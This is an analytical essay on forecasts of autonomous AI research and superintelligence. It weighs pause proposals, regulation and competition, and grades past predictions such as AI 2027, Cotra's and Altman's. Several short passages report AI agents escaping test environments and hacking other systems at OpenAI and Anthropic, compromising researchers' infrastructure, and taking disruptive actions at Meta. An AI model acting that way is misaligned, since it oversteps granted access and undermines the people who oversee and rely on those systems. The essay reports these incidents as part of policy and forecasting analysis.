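The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay, but it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result is a check on the calculation, not independent evidence. They consider even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait small, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

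How far behind it is depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose AI does all the research, and progress at any moment is proportional to the ability of the model then in use. With a wait of *d* days, that model is *d* days old. If ability would grow at a rate *r* without a wait, it grows at a lower rate *s* with one, where:

*s* = *r* × e^(−*s* × *d*)

Here are the doubling times this gives for two starting speeds (the speeds are invented).

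| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 100 days | 126 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |

The same 60-day wait makes a slow loop take about 39% longer to double and makes a fast loop take twice as long to double. This probably explains why the AI Futures Project finds a longer delay to TED-AI than to SAR. Most of the extra delay would come after AI had taken over research, when two-month-old models would be badly out of date.

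The wait works only if companies apply it honestly. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it with a series of small updates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, also objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. annawang's proposal deals with part of this problem by having the company file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, which starts the wait. The proposal lets training continue during the wait because stopping it would give companies a reason to test fewer versions, and better algorithms would accumulate for use when training resumed.

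### Holding back public release

Delaying a model's public release can have little effect on internal research. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches quotes. In April, during the delay, Anthropic's staff reported large gains from AI. A delay could help research a little by leaving more chips for staff, although the company also gives up revenue that could pay for more chips.

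The hold matters more for the forecast about standing goals, because ordinary users can't give goals to a model they can't use. It also delays research at universities and other companies. If holds become common, outsiders will see evidence of autonomous research later, even if the research happens when forecast.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes a US export-control directive, issued soon after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. A similar order could also slow research if it covered a company's own foreign staff.

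### What governments require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). None of these steps requires a company to stop training or using a model, so they should hardly change the forecasts. But auditors could matter later if they make it possible to check that a company has paused.

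Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

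Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). This matters for autonomous research because a company could run it for months on models it never sells. If the exemption covers that work, the EU could delay the product but not the research behind it. If it doesn't, the Commission could ask, long before any release, how a company contains its agents. Even then, restricting access to the European market would mostly delay public use, though the threat of losing that market might persuade a company to change its internal practices.

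A US law could have a more direct effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, includes an emergency shutdown power. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement would depend on one official in the Commerce Department. If that official chose not to act, the states couldn't step in, because the bill overrides their laws. Amodei's proposals are the most relevant to the date of SAR because they would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases, but they are still only proposals.

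### Whether competition will undo the delays

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

If the leading company pauses alone, it can delay the world's first SAR only by about the length of its lead. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year, a rival builds the first SAR about three months later than the leader would have. Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a long pause in the United States alone would delay the first SAR by at most about a year. The delay could be somewhat longer if the followers depend on copying the leader.

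For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. In the group's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years, which would move SAR from 2027 to about 2029 or later. Semafor's *View* says the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" because it needs so much cooperation between world leaders.

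Rivals also need to be able to verify a pause. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders saw neither Anthropic's original November date nor any proof of the delay. It still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

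Competition can also encourage caution. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, OpenAI made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received everything they were promised. Both companies have also endorsed the July statement on pacing automated AI research, which 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement asks for the means to slow down but doesn't call for slowing down now.

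Pauses forced by accidents are harder for competition to undo. OpenAI shut down its training service because its agents had compromised the systems its researchers relied on. A company in that position has to stop for its own sake, whatever its rivals do. Such stoppages could become more frequent as agents become more capable and run for longer, though so far each has lasted only weeks.

The research-taste method puts the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 at 65%. Even a 20% chance that governments impose a long pause first would lower that to 52%.

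## How earlier predictions turned out

Nobody can check yet whether AI will do research without people in 2027 or 2028, but the dates for many related predictions have passed. Expert panels mostly predicted that AI would gain abilities later than it did. Company leaders and the *AI 2027* scenario mostly predicted dates that were somewhat too early.

The oldest predictions in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* reviews three predictions from an annual review of the field, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The last column matters because forecasters often grade themselves.

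| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Even odds by about 2050 that AI could solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems | AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and, with a mathematician, the Riemann hypothesis in November | A proof checker, for the Riemann hypothesis |
| The same | Even odds by about 2042 that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | Partly met in 2026, when people supply the problem | Nine reviewers in Google Cloud's study |
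| State of AI Report, 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass the best results in a complex environment | Missed | Its authors |
| State of AI Report, 2024 | A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts an AI-written paper | Met, at a workshop | Its authors |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | Agents make a meaningful discovery, from hypothesis to paper | No clear case | No outside judge |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | True of programming, rare in most other work | No agreed judge |
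| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find novel insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Met in mathematics | Mathematicians and proof checkers |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant is "plausible" by September 2026 | Declared met on September 6, 2026 | OpenAI |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Its authors |
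| 421 forecasters, for 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI and the survey's organisers |
| Most forecasters on the LEAP panel, 2025 | AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Benjamin Todd, a panel member |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours, for a model released in September | METR, where she now works |
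| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | The forecasters, using METR's estimate |

### Famous problems and ordinary papers

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem about 24 years later than it did. The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. AI probably met that standard somewhat before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Some might not count the Riemann hypothesis, because Levent Alpöge chose the approach, but excluding it wouldn't change the date because Navier–Stokes came first.

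The survey's wording affected the forecasts, but not enough to explain an error this large. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. For AI that beats people at every task, the first group's date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Even if the first wording had halved the 27-year forecast for mathematics, AI would still have been about ten years early.

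AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median estimate for the same kind of problem was about 2054, four years later than in the earlier survey, despite another year of progress. The two surveys' figures may summarise the answers differently, so the difference may not mean much.

Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with really new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, which he did in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

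The researchers in the survey also got the order wrong, expecting AI to write a high-quality machine-learning paper about eight years before it could solve a great mathematics problem. AI has now solved two of the great problems, but no system regularly gets papers into leading conferences unless people choose the problems or filter the results. A computer can check a proof, but a person has to judge whether an ordinary paper was worth writing, so the results in mathematics are a poor reason to bring every other date forward by 24 years.

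### Time horizons and benchmarks

When Cotra made her forecast on January 14, the longest time horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised that to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess for the time horizon was over 100 hours.

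METR's estimate of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is at her original 80th percentile, so her first forecast was too low, but not absurdly low. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after Astra's release, they would reach about 86 hours by the end of December, close to her revised guess. But the 40-hour estimate relies partly on new tasks METR built, so it isn't strictly comparable with the measurements she started from. She had expected this problem and doubted that her colleagues could build enough hard tasks to keep up.

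In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, that looks very unlikely. A miss wouldn't make her forecast wrong, because events given a 10% chance should not happen nine times out of ten.

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, were further off. In August 2025 he predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024 and read the scores too literally, since a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

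The 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis forecast results on the same test much more accurately. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity (62%, against a result of 82%) and simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). They were mostly young AI professionals, and half of them expected AI that could beat people at every task by 2030.

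Respondents who expected AI to take over research by 2030 forecast the next year's benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts of these scores are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about when AI will take over research. Two people can predict the same scores and still put that date decades apart, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work.

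### AI-written papers and discoveries

The State of AI Report's 2024 prediction came true because it included the words "or workshop". Sakana AI's accepted paper went to a workshop that was fairly easy to get into, and a forecast that named only the main conference would have failed. The prediction was still fair, since its wording was public beforehand.

The 2025 prediction is much stricter. People may set the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but the agent has to supply the central idea, decide what evidence matters and produce something that independent scientists take seriously. State of AI Report places a correct, new result just below this standard if a person chose the question.

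That rules out the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even though Claude found the core algorithm for Anthropic's version with no human input. FARS chose many of its own topics, but reviewers thought most of its papers were weak. The best candidate may be the lower bound that Claude found while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had asked for it. It could count as a hit under a generous standard but perhaps not under a stricter one, since Jarred Sumner had given Claude a famous problem to work on and twice had to get it started.

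Benaich (2026) writes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement. His example of what agents can already do is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, in which an agent edits the code for training a small model, runs five-minute experiments all night and keeps the changes that help. The metric is fixed in advance, so the agent doesn't need to decide what counts as progress. Benaich wants to see agents develop scientific taste next, including the ability to tell when to abandon a familiar approach.

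### The verdict on the research intern

The wording of OpenAI's goal changed before the deadline. In October 2025 Altman spoke of an "intern-level AI research assistant". In March 2026 the goal was an "autonomous AI research intern", according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The system OpenAI announced in September works "under human direction".

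Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment of the result, and that most of the evidence is about spending. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000.

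OpenAI had some better evidence that agents were useful. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help on a main internal channel, and apparently didn't post them on another channel instead. One team stopped holding advice sessions because so few people came. This suggests that agents now give help that colleagues used to give, though troubleshooting is only a small part of an intern's work.

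OpenAI probably met its goal by its own definition, which covers tasks of up to a few days under direction. METR, an outside group, found that GPT-6 Astra completes about half of METR's week-long test tasks, which supports the claim.

OpenAI's own records give less support for calling the system "autonomous". A curve fitted to its October success rates, of the kind METR uses, implies a success rate of only about 20% on tasks of two or three working days. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the eight-hour tasks it is based on. But a human intern who finished only one in five such assignments without help would need a lot of supervision. Jakub Pachocki had originally wanted a system that could complete whole packages of work. OpenAI has therefore built a useful assistant on schedule, but it hasn't shown that it built the more independent one it described in March.

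### Agents at work

Altman's forecast that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 is hard to grade, because a prediction that something may happen can't be wrong and nobody knows what counts as joining the workforce. It was basically right for programmers. Claude Code, a coding agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026.

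In other areas, the forecast was too early. Agent adoption was still below 10% in nearly every business department, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. *AI 2027* was more accurate about consumer agents, which it predicted would "struggle to get widespread usage" in 2025.

Predictions that AI would replace whole groups of workers have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a collection of news about public predictions, covers two of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, thought hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon outperform them. Radiologists still do the work, though it has changed. Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and rely on agents, but abandoned the plan after the agents took what a report called "large-scale, disruptive actions".

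When leaders of AI companies say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher was 29 months away when the company announced it, so the same rule gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033. Todd based the rule on short-range predictions, so it may not hold for a target this distant.

### How fast *AI 2027* came true

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to compare the pace of events with the pace it predicted. If an event predicted for ten months after publication takes 20 months, the actual pace is half the predicted one. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted one.

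In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They averaged over categories, such as revenue or computing power, so that a category with many predictions didn't dominate. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

One result depended on which version of the forecast they used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line they published, which contained an error. Naam compares AI's performance with the figure in the original scenario, so that error may explain some of the shortfall he finds.

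By August, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The team had also dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, one of which had fallen well behind the prediction. The rise is therefore partly due to a change in which predictions were counted.

The range shifts the forecast by several months. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then research during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, this would start after 23 months, in March 2027. At 70% it would start after 30 months, in October, and at 65% in December. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that slower growth in companies' computing power and staff would delay the 65% date to mid-2028. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was later still, at 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

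The scenario was also wrong about things other than speed. The team predicted that China would have combined its main AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but there was little sign of that. Their biggest error was overestimating how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. Their revenue forecasts were too low. They predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

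In February, AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures most clearly behind schedule. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the team thought it was five months ahead.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The table lists the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for TED-AI, taken from the history in AI Futures Project's January post and the later updates. Some dates are approximate.

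| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026, after the new model of December | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Around 2028 | Around 2028 |

In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the team's forecast for superintelligence had slipped by about three years, to 2034. This was not a retraction of the team's earlier views, since ten months later every member gave at least a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

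In the April revision, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because new models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons and METR's revised set of tasks showed a steeper trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC would require, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change accounts for about six months, so roughly a third of his revision came from a new opinion about what AC requires, which no measurement could settle.

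In August the team started using coding uplift and revenue as well as time horizons, and its forecast dates hardly changed. Lifland then wrote that he was glad he had set his 2025 forecast later than his model's output, to allow for mistakes in the model. Three months later, evidence from Anthropic suggested an earlier date.

### Responsive forecasters or weak evidence

The team deserves credit for publishing its changes and the reasons for them. Forecasters who never changed their estimates would be more suspicious, given how much happened in those 19 months. The recent changes are also small compared with both men's longer-term shift toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

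A shift in a forecaster's median date can make a change of mind look bigger than it is. In December 2025 Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. If he spread the probability evenly between those dates, it rose by about eight percentage points a year. Moving his median 18 months earlier therefore meant raising the chance of AC by the new date by only about 12 points, from 38% to 50%.

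Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row from February 2025, then earlier three times in a row. If a forecast already takes account of all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. If a coin flip decided the direction of each move, seven moves would reverse direction at most once about 11% of the time. The pattern is therefore a slight sign that he adjusts too slowly and needs several steps to reach the date that the evidence supports. If so, his next move is more likely to be to an earlier date.

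The passage of time explains some of the moves to later dates, because the expected date of an event that hasn't happened yet should usually drift later even without bad news. But it explains only part of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast, which moved back by more than two years in the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026.

The less-than-4% forecast is more worrying than any change in the medians. It concerned the speed of AI progress, which is central to the model, and the deadline was only three months away. Events with a 4% chance do happen, and METR's estimate may be too high. Still, a model that can be this far off over three months probably can't predict SAR's arrival to within a few months. The changes in direction were mostly reasonable responses to news, but their size suggests that the evidence for 2027 over the early 2030s, or the reverse, is weaker than any single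 update implies.

### Are capability forecasts late and deployment forecasts early?

According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with prizes for accuracy underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of published research and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. This fits the common view that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will matter. The analysis was published with the caution that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the results.

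The first half of the rule has mostly held since then. Experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated recent progress, with the largest errors in mathematics. People who already expected very fast progress are the exception. *AI 2027* and the 421 forecasters both overestimated AI's 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified.

The second half has held up less well. The 421 forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were more bullish than nearly anyone else. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most members of the LEAP panel also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Forecasters mostly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

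The forecasts that expected change too soon were mainly about how organisations and the public would respond to AI. The 421 forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Meta, Hinton and to some extent Altman expected workplaces to change faster than they have. Getting a company to reorganise around an AI tool seems to be harder than selling it one.

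*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the survey. Companies could reach that figure using only chatbots that respond to prompts, so even if the forecast proves correct, it won't show that they have moved to goal-directed use.

### How people choose and grade predictions

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that came true or failed spectacularly. Suppose 200 commentators each make a bold prediction with a 3% chance of success. About six will be right by luck, and those six will get the attention. Schmidt's successful forecast about mathematics should raise our opinion of him a little, but we would learn more from his other forecasts. Epoch AI's analysis is better evidence because the organisers wrote all the questions in advance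 and reported every result.

Public scorecards don't always grade predictions reliably. AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by three well-known forecasters, with AI helping to grade them. One is Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that big technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The index counts it as confirmed because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned more than $270 billion from cloud computing. Aschenbrenner may well have been right, but the figure doesn't show it because much of that money pays for ordinary storage and software.

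Forecasters don't always grade themselves generously. State of AI Report marked its own 2023 prediction as a miss, Todd called his mathematics forecast "woefully off", and the AI Futures Project chose to publish its 4% figure. A bigger problem is a target that is still loosely defined at its deadline, as with OpenAI's research intern. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could reduce the problem by publishing now which tasks the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help it may have. An outside group such as METR could then run the test.
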